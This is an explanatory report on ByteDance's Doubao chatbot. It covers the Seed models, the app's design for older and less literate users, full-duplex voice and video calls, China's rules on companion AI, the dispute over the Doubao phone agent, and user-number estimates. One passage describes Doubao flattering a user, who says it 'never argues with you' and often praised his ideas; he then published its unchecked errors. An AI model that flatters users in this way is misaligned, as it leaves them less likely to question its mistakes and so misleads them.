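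ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes how the team tried to improve the model for ordinary users. Many users' questions come with a screenshot, a chart or a scanned page, so the team worked on reading images accurately. It also worked on following long instructions with several conditions. The model comes in three sizes, Pro, Lite and Mini, so developers can choose between speed and ability.

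The claim about cost is only partly right. A million output tokens from Seed 2.0 Pro cost $2.37, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $14 for GPT-5.2. Claude is more than ten times as expensive, but GPT-5.2 is only about six times as expensive for output tokens and less than four times for input tokens. These are also the prices customers pay, which a company can set close to or below its costs to win business, so they don't prove that the model is equally cheap to run.

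The claim to have matched the leaders needs more caution. In the model card, ByteDance's researchers report scores on a par with the best foreign models on standard tests, but they acknowledge "considerable gaps" with Claude in coding and a clear gap with Gemini in knowledge of uncommon facts, which they describe as closely related to users' experience. They took care in their testing, and for the agent tests they credited each rival with the higher of its published score and the one they had measured. In the Into Asia interview, Zhang Chi said that team leaders at Seed concentrated on the tests they were responsible for, because the results affected their evaluations, and that the high scores didn't carry over to real use. He had heard from friends that other Chinese companies did the same.

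The newest major language model in the app seems to be Seed 2.1. ByteDance released it on 23 June 2026, and it was already running in Doubao that day, according to 杨 (2026) in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*. It can plan a project, work through files in different formats and use other software. ByteDance also said it understood video more accurately and could finish a programming job from the request to the final check. 杨's article largely repeats the company's announcement, including a comparison with GPT-5.5, so it is good evidence of what ByteDance released but not of how well the model works.

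### How ByteDance strengthened Seed

Seed grew partly by taking over older teams. Zhang Chi recalls that ByteDance dismantled its AI Lab and that nearly everyone there ended up at Seed. In August 2024 ByteDance also hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba, where he had worked on the Qwen language models. Wu Yonghui joined from Google DeepMind in February 2025, after 17 years at Google, and became head of Seed. The department now has about a thousand researchers and engineers, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *ByteDance prepara agente de IA para competir com Meta, OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report.

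Zhou and Wu had experience building large models at companies that were then ahead of ByteDance. It is hard to say how much of the later progress was due to them, because DeepSeek's success came at almost the same time as Wu's arrival and would have pushed Seed towards reasoning models under any leader.

Product work has gradually taken up more of the department. Zhang Chi's team set out to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a project he thinks was mainly for publicity. After the team reached silver-medal standard in summer 2025, managers expected it to help improve the main models, and he found the work less interesting.

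A reorganisation in August 2026 went further in this direction. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists four new departments. One handles the data for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Another, Horizon RL, works on reinforcement learning, to judge by its name. The other two adapt the finished model to products. The Work team handles business uses and agents for Doubao and Dola, and the Chat team handles ordinary conversation. This should shorten the time between a user's complaint and a change in the model. That delay had been the weak point of keeping Seed and Flow apart.

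### How far the models trail the leaders

Doubao doesn't run on China's best language model. In September 2026 ByteDance was still trying to catch up with Alibaba and Moonshot, according to The Star's *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026). Zhang Chi doesn't think Seed reached first place in China while he was there. So model quality can't be the main reason Doubao has more users than its Chinese rivals, although the model had to be good enough for people to come back.

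In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had begun to train a much larger model, with as many as 10 trillion parameters, according to three people who knew about it. OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic’s Mythos* summarises the report. Kimi K3, the largest Chinese model released by then, has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Pre-training usually takes three to six months, so it would end between November 2026 and February 2027 if all went well, and the model would need months of further work before release. TechNode's article mentions a plan, then still under discussion, for a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. The two accounts may describe the same model, and its final size may not be settled.

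A model of that size would be expensive to offer for free. At two bytes per parameter, one copy would fill the memory of 250 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If it used a tenth of its parameters for each token, as Seed1.5-Thinking does, it would need 50 times as much computing per token as that model does. ByteDance could reduce the computing by activating a smaller share of the parameters, or it could keep the largest model for difficult work and run the Doubao app on a smaller one.

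ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told an internal meeting that the company could compete for the lead, but not before 2029 or 2030, according to people familiar with the meeting who spoke to Bloomberg. Jornal 24 Horas relayed their account on 12 November 2026. The article also describes this as a wait of up to three years, which sounds like a deadline, but its more exact wording gives 2029 as the earliest date. Zhang was trying to motivate his own researchers, so he had little reason to exaggerate how far behind ByteDance was.

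Zhang Yiming attributed much of the gap to training data, and Zhu Wenjia gave figures for it in his December speech. By industry estimates, he said, the leading laboratories pre-train their models on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as much as Chinese companies use. At least half of that may be text that other models generated for training. To get 100 trillion usable tokens of such text, a laboratory might have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard most of them. Even with a model as efficient as Seed1.5-Thinking, generating that many would take about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly seven times as many as training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model described earlier.

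Zhu said that the leading laboratories also get more high-value data from their users. Doubao's audience is huge, but it helps less with this than its size suggests. A programmer who spends an hour correcting a model's code probably gives its developers more useful data than many people asking about the weather.

The leaders can also experiment more often. Zhang Chi said ByteDance needed about half a year to complete a full round of training, while Google was rumoured to need three months. If the rumour is roughly right, Google can learn from its mistakes twice as often as ByteDance. Zhang Chi believes the gap is widening. Zhu was more hopeful, saying that ByteDance's internal models had improved fairly quickly in pre-training this year and that the company hoped to catch up as soon as possible.

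## How the app was designed for ordinary users

Doubao leads its Chinese rivals without having the best Chinese model, and the app itself may be part of the reason. The market research firm Counterpoint Research makes this case in *How ByteDance Cracked the Code for Consumer AI in China*, arguing that ByteDance built Doubao as a consumer product from the start, while many competitors presented their apps as technical demonstrations or as a way to attract business customers.

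### A name, a face and a voice

ByteDance named its chatbot after a bean-paste bun. Alex Zhu, who runs Doubao, explained in a 2024 speech that the name should sound like a close friend's nickname. Baidu's Ernie Bot, by contrast, is named after one of the company's research models.

The app's icon, a cartoon face, has the same purpose. It also helps newcomers who get no hint from an empty text box, since nearly everyone knows how to talk to a person. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, visited a class where older people learn to use Doubao for tasks such as finding recipes and planning trips. Terms like "input box" meant nothing to the pupils, so the teachers told them to look for "the little girl avatar". If a phone was on mute, the teacher explained that the little girl couldn't talk just then.

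ByteDance put speech ahead of typing for a similar reason. Most people write Chinese on a phone by spelling out the Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, which is awkward for anyone who had little schooling or grew up speaking a dialect. According to KrASIA's *Auntie AI*, Doubao's advertisements stress that people who can't read can still use it by talking, in a local dialect if they like. One older user said the app understood her heavily accented Cantonese. Doubao also addresses elderly users as "grandpa" or "grandma".

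The last choice was to put many tools into one app. Doubao had a few specialised helpers from the start, and in November 2024 ByteDance began testing a tool with a small group of users that turns text or pictures into video clips, as The Star's *ByteDance adds video generator to China’s most popular AI chatbot Doubao* (2024) reported. Each new tool has an immediate audience because users don't have to find and install another app. Adding tools risks cluttering the app, but Zhu Jiahui, a software salesperson quoted in South China Morning Post's *China’s hottest AI bot*, thought Doubao had avoided this and was easy to use despite its many features. The chat format probably helps, because users can ask for a picture without knowing which menu the picture tool is in.

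### What happens during a video call

ByteDance added video calls in May 2025. Users could start a voice call and switch on the phone's camera, according to Tech Edition's *ByteDance adds real-time video chat to Doubao AI*. Since August 2026 the calls have run on a model called SeedRealtime.

Suppose someone is standing in front of an unfamiliar washing machine and wants to wash a jumper:

1. She chooses "make a call" in the chat, which opens the video screen. (The call is free, as the technology site Kocpc notes.) The app starts to send sound and pictures to the model, which almost certainly runs on ByteDance's servers, since models of this kind are too large for most phones.
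2. She points at a button and asks, "Do I press this one for wool?" The model processes her voice and the pictures together as they arrive.
3. A television is on in the background. From the sound, the picture and the conversation so far, the model estimates which voice belongs to the user, whether she is talking to it, and whether she has finished or only paused.
4. The words don't identify the button, so the model uses the position of her finger and the labels on the machine. The picture also helps it choose between words that sound alike, of which Chinese has a great many.
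5. It answers aloud, after a web search if it needs one. It goes on watching and listening while it speaks, so she can interrupt, and it may speak up without a question if she then turns the dial too far.

Older systems do this with a chain of separate programs. One detects when the user has stopped speaking, and another turns the speech into text. A model that can read images then processes the text and a picture, and a last program reads out the reply. Each program waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. The chain also loses information, because an angry question and a cheerful one may have identical transcripts. ByteDance Seed's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026) reports that, in human evaluations, the single model halved problems with the pace of conversation, such as cutting users off or reacting to background chatter.

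The ability to listen while speaking is called full duplex. A telephone is full duplex, while a walkie-talkie, on which only one person can talk at a time, is half duplex. Doubao's voice calls became full duplex in April 2026, four months before its video calls did. ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) reports that the new model responded about a quarter of a second faster and started talking too early 40% less often. The researchers also found that conversations with it were still considerably less fluent than conversations between people.

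### Designing the product before the model was ready

People at ByteDance told Caixin that the team first designed the product it wanted and expected the model to catch up. This is unusual, since a feature may be poor for months. But it makes sense if models are improving quickly, because a team that designs only for today's model may have to start again when the next one arrives.

Doubao could read its answers aloud in August 2023. ByteDance released a model that went directly from speech to speech on 20 January 2025, and 15 months later it released one that could listen while it talked. By then, the researchers had taken goals from the product's design. ByteDance Seed's *Doubao Realtime Voice Model Is Available Upon Release! High EQ and IQ* (2025) describes how the team collected recordings with a wide range of emotions and trained the model to respond in a suitable tone. One of its examples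 is the computer companion in the film *Her*.

Dialects are an even better example of the model catching up with what the product team wanted. The January 2025 model could handle only a few, and the researchers say it picked up some of them from its general training data, without any targeted work.

With video calls, the model came first. ByteDance released a Doubao model that could recognise objects and scenes in December 2024, according to 熊's (2024) stockbroker's report, *火山引擎FORCE总结及API收入预期*. The calls came five months later. The team may well have designed them earlier, but it couldn't offer them until a model could interpret images. So "product first" describes how ByteDance planned, but only sometimes the order in which it released things.

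In ByteDance's own test, the 2025 voice model scored 4.36 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, against 3.18 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. More than 30% of the testers found GPT-4o "too AI", while fewer than 2% said this of Doubao. But there were only 27 testers, none older than 33, and ByteDance's percentages imply that 24 of them already used Doubao. All the conversations were in Chinese. The result is a reasonable sign that young Chinese users liked the voice, but it doesn't show how well the model worked for people like the grandparents in the advertisements.

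### Who uses the app and why they stay

There is no good public breakdown of Doubao's users, so the evidence on individuals is mostly anecdotal. A consultant in Hangzhou told the South China Morning Post about using it to edit text and organise ideas. Older people have also become an important audience. China Daily (2026) reports that Chinese technology companies have spent billions of yuan promoting AI assistants, particularly to people aged 50 and over. One user it interviewed, a man named Li, relied on Doubao for travel history, posts in English and teaching rotas.

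The stronger evidence is retention, the share of people still using an app some time after they first open it. QuestMobile, a Chinese data firm, found that Doubao's retention was about 15 percentage points higher than its rivals'. If a rival kept 30 of every 100 new users, Doubao would keep 45, which is 50% more users for the same spending on advertising.

People may keep using Doubao because they like its friendly voice or because they see reminders of it inside Douyin, and retention figures don't distinguish between these reasons. When ByteDance introduced the full-duplex voice, it compared users who had the new model with users who had the old one. Because only the voice model differed, the comparison separates its effect from that of the advertising. Satisfaction with calls was 8.34 percentage points higher with the new model. Its users also talked for longer and were more likely to come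 back, but ByteDance gave no figures for these two effects, so they may be small.

Critics say, with some justification, that many of Doubao's features are copies. Grace, the test version, worked much like ChatGPT. OpenAI demonstrated speech-to-speech conversation in May 2024, eight months before Doubao had it, and let ChatGPT's voice mode use a camera that December. The American service Character.AI was already letting people create their own chatbot characters in 2022. But Doubao did not always come later. The South China Morning Post noted in November 2024 that it had a function ChatGPT had only recently acquired. Most people in China could not use ChatGPT, so Doubao's version of a feature was often the first they had seen.

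Doubao was not always the most capable app. In March 2026, a user could order milk tea through Alibaba's Qwen and pay for it without leaving the chat (Michigan Public, 2026). Alibaba owns the platform the shops use and the payment service, so Doubao's disadvantage came more from limits on what ByteDance could connect it to than from its design.

Doubao's friendly manner also has drawbacks. "It never argues with you," said Li, whose ideas Doubao often praised. Li also published a post polished by Doubao without carefully checking it, and followers pointed out that a well-known merchant's name was wrong. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), a 2025 study by Shanghai Jiao Tong University found that nearly a third of users, young and old, were almost completely unaware that AI can make things up. Doubao's friendly tone probably makes these users less likely to check its answers.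 ByteDance has made the app easy for people with little computer experience, who are also the least prepared for its mistakes.

### The end of user-made characters

Doubao also let people create their own characters and talk to them. It stopped doing so on 15 July 2026, the day China's rules on human-like AI took effect.

The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of the rules in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. An official named users' emotional dependence as one of the risks that prompted the rules, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, question-and-answer tools and work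 assistants are exempt if they don't do this. The draft had covered emotional interaction in general, so the word "ongoing" makes the final rules less likely to apply to an ordinary chatbot.

Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* sets out providers' main duties. Under Article 8, providers must not indulge users in ways that make them emotionally dependent or harm their real relationships. They can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and users under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services. After two hours of continuous use, the service must suggest a break. Providers must assess the safety of such a service when they launch it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, both of which Doubao had passed long before.

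ByteDance and Alibaba told users on Saturday 4 July that they would remove the characters, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). Yicai's report gives the date as 3 June, which is probably an error. Existing characters stopped working on 15 July, and users could view their old conversations until 15 October, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026).

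Just Security found distraught users on the social network Rednote. Some were mourning characters they had modelled on dead relatives, and others were about to lose what they regarded as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents were relieved. Other users asked why the companies had not checked people's identities or charged for the feature if the aim was to protect children, according to Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*.

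The case for the rules applies to adults as well as children, because adults can also become dependent on chatbots, and a company that profits from frequent use has little reason to discourage it. *Elder AI Companionship in China’s Rapidly Aging Society*, a review of research on AI companions in general, finds that older people use them mainly because they need emotional support. Some of the studies report less loneliness, while others suggest that chatbots can make it worse. Because the evidence is so mixed, both the regulator's caution and the users' anger are understandable.

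The abruptness is harder to defend, and the companies share the blame with the regulator. Lv reports that the companies cited uncertainty about the rules because the detailed standards weren't out yet. The law scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, agree that the central concepts need better definitions. But ByteDance stayed in the business by directing users to Maoxiang, its separate app for chatting with characters, which suggests that it mainly wanted to keep the legal risk away from Doubao. Maoxiang's privacy policy in July said only that the app "may" verify a user's age, so the move didn't necessarily make children safer.

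Doubao itself kept its character, including its nickname and warm voice. Just Security points out that a study tool can become a friend without anyone having built it for that purpose, but Doubao's designers intended it to give people companionship as well as answers. If regulators later interpret "ongoing emotional interaction" more broadly, the rules could cover the main assistant, and ByteDance would have to change the friendly design it started with.

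### The phone assistant and its opponents

Alibaba could connect Qwen to its own shops, while ByteDance tried to have Doubao use other companies' apps as a person would. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with a Doubao assistant built into the operating system. The phone cost 3,499 yuan, about $500, and the limited stock sold out at once, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025).

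A user might ask the assistant to find the cheapest seller of a kettle. It would open one shopping app, read the screen, work out where to tap, simulate the tap and look at the next screen, then do the same in another app. ByteDance's demonstration included Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, three of China's largest shopping services, as well as restaurant and travel apps. The assistant could also store details on the phone for later questions. In an example from Scientific American, the phone's owner could ask which seat they had on last week's train.

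Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out with a message about an abnormal login environment. The Agricultural Bank of China's app was among the other apps that blocked the assistant, according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the game Honor of Kings also restricted the phone. Tencent denied targeting the phone. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and later limited what it could do in financial apps and games.

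The app companies' main argument was security. Sacks (2026) writes in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that the assistant could see everything on the screen and tap as if it were the owner, so a bank could not tell the two apart. Criminals who gained control of the assistant would have the same access. Users also worried after a video seemed to show one person's bank balance on other devices logged in to Doubao. Yeoh Chai Yeow, a security specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), offers a more innocent explanation for the blocks: simulated taps look like fraud, so they set off existing controls.

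ByteDance replied that the assistant acted only on a user's explicit command. Its defenders thought the other companies were protecting their income. A shopping app earns money from the advertisements people see as they browse, and users don't see them when an assistant goes straight to the cheapest kettle. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had taken a bite out of someone else's cake. Tencent had acted against rivals on privacy grounds before. It reported Huawei to regulators in 2017 over a phone that used WeChat conversations to make suggestions, and in 2020 it blocked links from ByteDance's Feishu.

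Security concerns and competition probably both motivated the resistance to the assistant. The banks are the best evidence that the security concern was real, because they don't compete with ByteDance for people's attention. Tencent and Alibaba do, so they would have had reason to resist even a perfectly safe assistant.

A source familiar with the matter denied reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance over the Doubao AI phone, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). People in the industry told Sacks that officials wanted to see how the phone worked in practice before deciding whether to step in. Caixin found that most of the phone makers ByteDance approached refused to give Doubao such deep access to their phones, and some preferred to build assistants themselves.

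ByteDance released a consumer version of the Doubao Phone Assistant in September 2026, nine months after the first phone. It answers questions about what is on the screen and searches the owner's photos, messages and notes, but app control is still in beta, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). ByteDance was now emphasizing the functions that don't need another company's cooperation.

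### Xiaodou

In *ByteDance's Doubao reportedly preparing personal AI agent*, Wu (2026) writes that the team behind the phone assistant had meanwhile begun a project called Spell, which ByteDance started testing internally in April 2026. Spell became Xiaodou, or "little bean", a personal assistant that ByteDance opened on 24 November to people with an invitation code.

Doubao mostly responds to questions, while Xiaodou, its personal assistant product, is supposed to remember what users have told it and continue tasks in the background. In the official demonstration, described in 紫牛新闻's *豆包个人AI助理产品“小豆”开启邀请制公测* (2026), it remembers when someone opened a bag of cat food, estimates how much is left based on the usual amount used, and asks whether to buy more. It places the order only after the user agrees, then sets a reminder for the following month. It can also call a restaurant to request a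 table for four, but it cannot call private individuals or numbers abroad.

With the user's permission, Xiaodou connects to Douyin, Feishu, and calendar and health apps, 每日经济新闻 reports. ByteDance owns Douyin and Feishu, so Xiaodou can do a fair amount without triggering the safeguards that stopped the phone assistant. It will be much less useful if it can't also reach the apps people use to shop, bank and talk to their friends, and the user's permission may not be enough to give it access to WeChat.

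Xiaodou also needs far more information about a person than a chatbot does, because it has to keep a record of the household's habits to be useful. Someone who asks Doubao about cat food reveals only that question. ByteDance calls Xiaodou an exploratory product and plans to move its abilities gradually into the main Doubao app, but TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026) notes that the company has set no timetable.

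## How Doubao reached its users

Doubao had 26 million monthly users in May 2024 by ByteDance's count, as Zhang reported. By September 2026 it had 419 million, according to the data firm QuestMobile, whose figures appear in 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声* (2026). That is about a third of China's mobile internet users.

No single source covers Doubao's user numbers for the whole period. Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* gives nearly 60 million users for November 2024, citing AICPB, a site that ranks AI products. *Doubao Integrated Into Douyin Ecosystem*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, gives 157 million for August 2025. The figures for December 2025 and June 2026 come from Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026) and *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026).

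Two of the three daily user figures were leaked. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) attributes the first to people who knew ByteDance's internal data, and the Chinese outlet LatePost reported the latest. The other is a QuestMobile estimate in Shi and Guo's *Monthly App Tracker* (2026), a research note from the bank Nomura.

| Date | Users | Measure | Who counted | Reported by |
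|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 26 million | Monthly, phones and PCs | ByteDance | Zhang |
| November 2024 | Nearly 60 million | Monthly | AICPB | Silicon UK |
| August 2025 | 157 million | Monthly | QuestMobile | Sacra |
| December 2025 | 227 million | Monthly | Not named | Caixin |
| March 2026 | 345 million | Monthly | Probably QuestMobile | Press reports |
| June 2026 | 382.3 million | Monthly | QuestMobile | Caixin |
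| September 2026 | 419 million | Monthly | QuestMobile | 观点新媒体 |
| December 2025 | Over 100 million | Daily | ByteDance insiders | TechNode |
| February 2026 | 95.8 million | Daily | QuestMobile | Shi and Guo |
| September 2026 | Over 200 million | Daily | Not named | TechNode, from LatePost |

Doubao grew fastest in the winter of 2025–26. Between December and March it gained 118 million monthly users, or about 39 million a month. Over the next six months it gained about 12 million a month.

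### Why the figures disagree

Outside firms such as QuestMobile typically estimate an app's users nationwide from a sample of phones. China had 1.281 billion mobile internet users in September 2026. If 327 of every 1,000 phones in a sample opened Doubao that month, the estimate would be 419 million. (The 327 is calculated backwards from the published totals.) The estimate's accuracy depends on the sample. If the sample includes too few older people's phones, for example, the estimate will be too low for an app that older people like.

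The firms also count different things. When ByteDance announced its 26 million users in May 2024, Sensor Tower, another data firm, put Doubao at just over 4 million. Sensor Tower had counted only iPhones and iPads in China, where most phones run Android, and ByteDance had also included PCs, so both figures could easily be right.

Firms get different results even when they try to measure much the same thing. According to Peng's *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*, QuestMobile counted 56 million monthly users in November 2024. This is a little below AICPB's figure. iDigital's *2024年移动端AI应用场景研究报告* (2025) gives 46.9 million for 2024, on mobile devices only. A change of 10 or 20% from one firm's figure to another's is therefore poor evidence that the audience changed.

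The daily figures for the winter of 2025–26 differ by more. Insiders said Doubao had passed 100 million daily users in December, but QuestMobile's figures imply only 74.5 million in January. Caixin described the 100 million as a peak across several platforms, which explains some of the difference, since an average for phones alone would be lower. QuestMobile may also have underestimated the audience, but outsiders cannot check.

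*AI设备爆发式增长54% 豆包登顶APP增速榜首* (中财网, 2026) gives a separate count for September 2026, measured in devices, that also puts Doubao above 400 million. It reports quarterly growth of only 0.96% for the app, whereas QuestMobile's figures for June and September imply 9.6%. A decimal point may be misplaced, or QuestMobile's September figure, which it describes as a deduplicated total, may cover more than its June figure for the app. In the second case, Doubao's growth had slowed by more than the table suggests.

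### What "standalone" leaves out

QuestMobile's ranking of "AI-native" apps excludes phone makers' built-in assistants, as 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026) notes. It also counts AI features inside other apps separately. Doubao is far ahead on this narrower definition. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen had 167.2 million monthly users, DeepSeek had 130 million and Tencent's Yuanbao had 49.8 million.

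Many people use more than one AI-native app. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) reports that 499 million people used at least one in May 2026, well below the sum of the apps' individual user counts. Doubao added 13.78 million users in June, so it had about 368.5 million in May, or nearly three in four users of AI-native apps.

AI features inside other apps also have large audiences. In an earlier QuestMobile count, summarised by the website Parameter, Baidu's AI search had 347 million users, the AI in Douyin had 215 million and the AI in WeChat had 166 million. Some of these people may only have seen an AI-written answer above their search results, but the ranking of standalone apps still leaves out much everyday AI use, including some in ByteDance's own products.

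Doubao's lead also doesn't extend to office work. 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) gives Qwen's office product 46.7 million monthly users in October 2026, Tencent's WorkBuddy 36.7 million and Doubao Work 19.3 million. Doubao Work launched only on 25 August, so it may catch up. But ByteDance apparently can't simply move its consumer audience to a different kind of product.

### Overtaking Ernie Bot

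Baidu's Ernie Bot was the first popular Chinese chatbot. Doubao overtook it in total downloads during 2023 and in monthly users on Apple devices by the spring of 2024. iResearch (2024), which estimates traffic on mobile devices generally, dates the change to June 2024. Doubao's lead was small at first, with almost 9 million downloads on Apple devices in the year to April 2024, compared with 8 million for Ernie.

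ByteDance then began to advertise heavily. It spent 18 million yuan (about $2.5 million) promoting Doubao in April and May 2024 combined, and 124 million yuan in the first ten days of June, according to Silicon UK. Its average daily spending rose about fortyfold, from roughly 0.3 million yuan to 12.4 million.

Chinese AI companies together spent more than 500 million yuan on advertising in the third quarter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads, report finds* (2024). ByteDance spent 200 million of that and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, spent 150 million, according to *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads to stand out* (2024), Best of AI's digest of the same story. Some people in China worried that AI companies were putting marketable products ahead of basic research.

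These figures add up to at least 342 million yuan, or about $48 million, for ByteDance's AI advertising in 2024. The full-year total must be higher, because the figures leave out the first quarter, the last quarter and most of June. The third-quarter figure may include advertising for apps other than Doubao.

The companies don't publish their advertising costs. The third-quarter estimates come from AppGrowing, a marketing analytics firm that works from earnings reports and other firms' marketing data. ByteDance's spending is particularly hard to estimate because it owns many of the places where it advertises. If an advertiser would pay 20 yuan for every thousand views of a Douyin advertisement, ByteDance would give up 20 million yuan of income by showing a billion advertisements for Doubao instead, but it would pay nobody. An estimate could reasonably include that amount or leave it out.

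Doubao's audience roughly doubled after the June campaign, from 27.5 million monthly users at the end of that month to 56 million in November, by QuestMobile's count. The advertising very likely helped, but Kimi was also growing quickly in the same period, and ByteDance upgraded its models in August. ByteDance's figure of 26 million for May comes from a different count, so the small gap between it and QuestMobile's June figure doesn't show that the campaign had little effect.

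### The routes through Douyin

Douyin had about 880 million monthly users in January 2025. In late 2024 and early 2025, ByteDance began testing links to Doubao in the app, among users' private messages and beside videos, according to Sacra. Even if only one in ten Douyin users followed a link, that would bring Doubao about 88 million people, whom a start-up such as Moonshot would have to pay to reach.

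Viewers can also tag Doubao in the comments under a Douyin video. Someone watching a cooking video might ask which flour to use, and Doubao replies publicly. The person asking gets help without leaving the video, and other viewers see what the chatbot can do. A good answer under a popular video may reach far more people than a private conversation would.

Doubao and Douyin link to each other. Doubao can include Douyin videos in its answers, so someone who asks how to repair a tap may then watch a plumber on Douyin. This reduces the advertising income ByteDance loses when people ask a chatbot first.

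Images made with Doubao advertise it outside ByteDance's own apps. Each has a small watermark naming the app, which stays on the image when a user sends it to friends on WeChat. Tencent, which owns WeChat, has blocked links from a ByteDance app before, but the watermark doesn't need a link to advertise Doubao. Chinese rules have required visible labels on AI-generated images since September 2025, and ByteDance benefits from including its product's name.

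One photo feature, a three-frame collage, drove millions of downloads a day, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*. From August to December 2025 the app gained 70 million monthly users, or fewer than 600,000 a day, so either that download rate didn't last long or many of the downloads came from people who had installed Doubao before or soon stopped using it.

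Insiders told TechNode and KrASIA that ByteDance had spent less on marketing and finding users for Doubao than for any of its other products that reached 100 million daily users. TechNode attributes the low spending to unpaid traffic from Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The claim is plausible, but it depends on what ByteDance counts as spending. Douyin had to find its audience without the promotion it later gave Doubao, so its marketing was bound to cost more.

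It isn't clear how many people use Doubao only inside Douyin. Sacra writes that ByteDance gained Doubao's 157 million monthly users by integrating the chatbot with Douyin and making it a social media feature. But the 157 million is QuestMobile's figure for the separate app, and it probably excludes people who only tag Doubao in comments. Douyin may have sent many of those users to the app, but Sacra doesn't show how many.

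### Losing first place to DeepSeek

Doubao was the leading Chinese chatbot app at the start of 2025, but DeepSeek overtook it within weeks. *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (李, 2025), an iResearch report, found that people used DeepSeek's app on 18.9 million devices in January, 88.3 million in February and more than 100 million in March.

Doubao lost first place even though it was growing too, from 48.2 million devices in January to 74.1 million in March. DeepSeek had attracted worldwide attention with a free reasoning model, which seems to have made people curious about chatbots in general, and some presumably tried both apps.

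李 argued that technical ability was still the core of competition in AI, and that a breakthrough by one start-up could wipe out everything its rivals had gained through commercial work. This was a reasonable conclusion in the spring of 2025, because DeepSeek had reached 100 million devices without an advertising campaign or an app like Douyin to promote it.

Tencent added DeepSeek's model to its Yuanbao app and advertised the app in nearly all of its products. Yicai's *Tencent’s Yuanbao AI Assistant Outpaces ByteDance, MoonShot Rivals for Downloads* reports that Tencent ran 55,000 advertisements for Yuanbao between 18 and 23 February 2025, 345% more than in the previous six days. By 22 February, Yuanbao ranked second for free downloads in Apple's Chinese store, behind DeepSeek's own app. ByteDance had not put DeepSeek's model into Doubao. It risked losing more users in the short term, but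 kept control of the model behind its main AI product.

Doubao was back in first place by August, with 157 million monthly users. QuestMobile found that almost 40% of the people leaving DeepSeek had moved to Doubao. This is good evidence that Doubao was the most popular alternative, but weaker evidence that people thought it was better. Doubao was already the second-largest app, so it would have received many of them even if they had chosen at random in proportion to each app's size. Some may also have used both all along and stopped opening DeepSeek.

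Former DeepSeek users probably don't account for most of Doubao's recovery either. If everyone on DeepSeek's 100 million devices in March had left, and 40% of them had gone to Doubao, Doubao would have gained 40 million users. Its audience grew by about 80 million between March and August, although this compares iResearch's count of devices with QuestMobile's count of users.

DeepSeek's app made it fairly easy for Doubao to catch up. In early 2025, DeepSeek's app offered little besides text chat and often showed a message that its servers were busy. Doubao already had voice calls and image tools, and it added video calls in May. The advantage Li described was real, but other companies could soon build their own reasoning models.

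### Advertising in 2025 and the Spring Festival Gala

During this recovery, three other apps had larger shares of AI advertising than Doubao, according to QuestMobile's ranking for 2025: Yuanbao, Qwen and Ant Afu, a health assistant from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Doubao still finished the year with the most users. In June 2026, Yuanbao and Ant Afu had fewer than 80 million monthly users combined, about a fifth of Doubao's total.

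The heavy advertising of 2024 can't fully explain Doubao's lead. It may have helped Doubao become well known early, which let ByteDance spend less later. But an advertising ranking may not include all the free help Doubao got from Douyin, and Tencent could promote Yuanbao in WeChat on similar terms.

The companies competed most openly during the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026. The state broadcaster CCTV showed the Spring Festival Gala, a variety programme with an enormous audience, on the eve of the new year, 16 February. ByteDance paid about 1 billion yuan (roughly $140 million) to be the gala's exclusive AI cloud partner, according to Caixin, and gave away more than 10,000 devices that ran on Doubao models. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 4.5 billion yuan on cash subsidies for people who used their AI apps.

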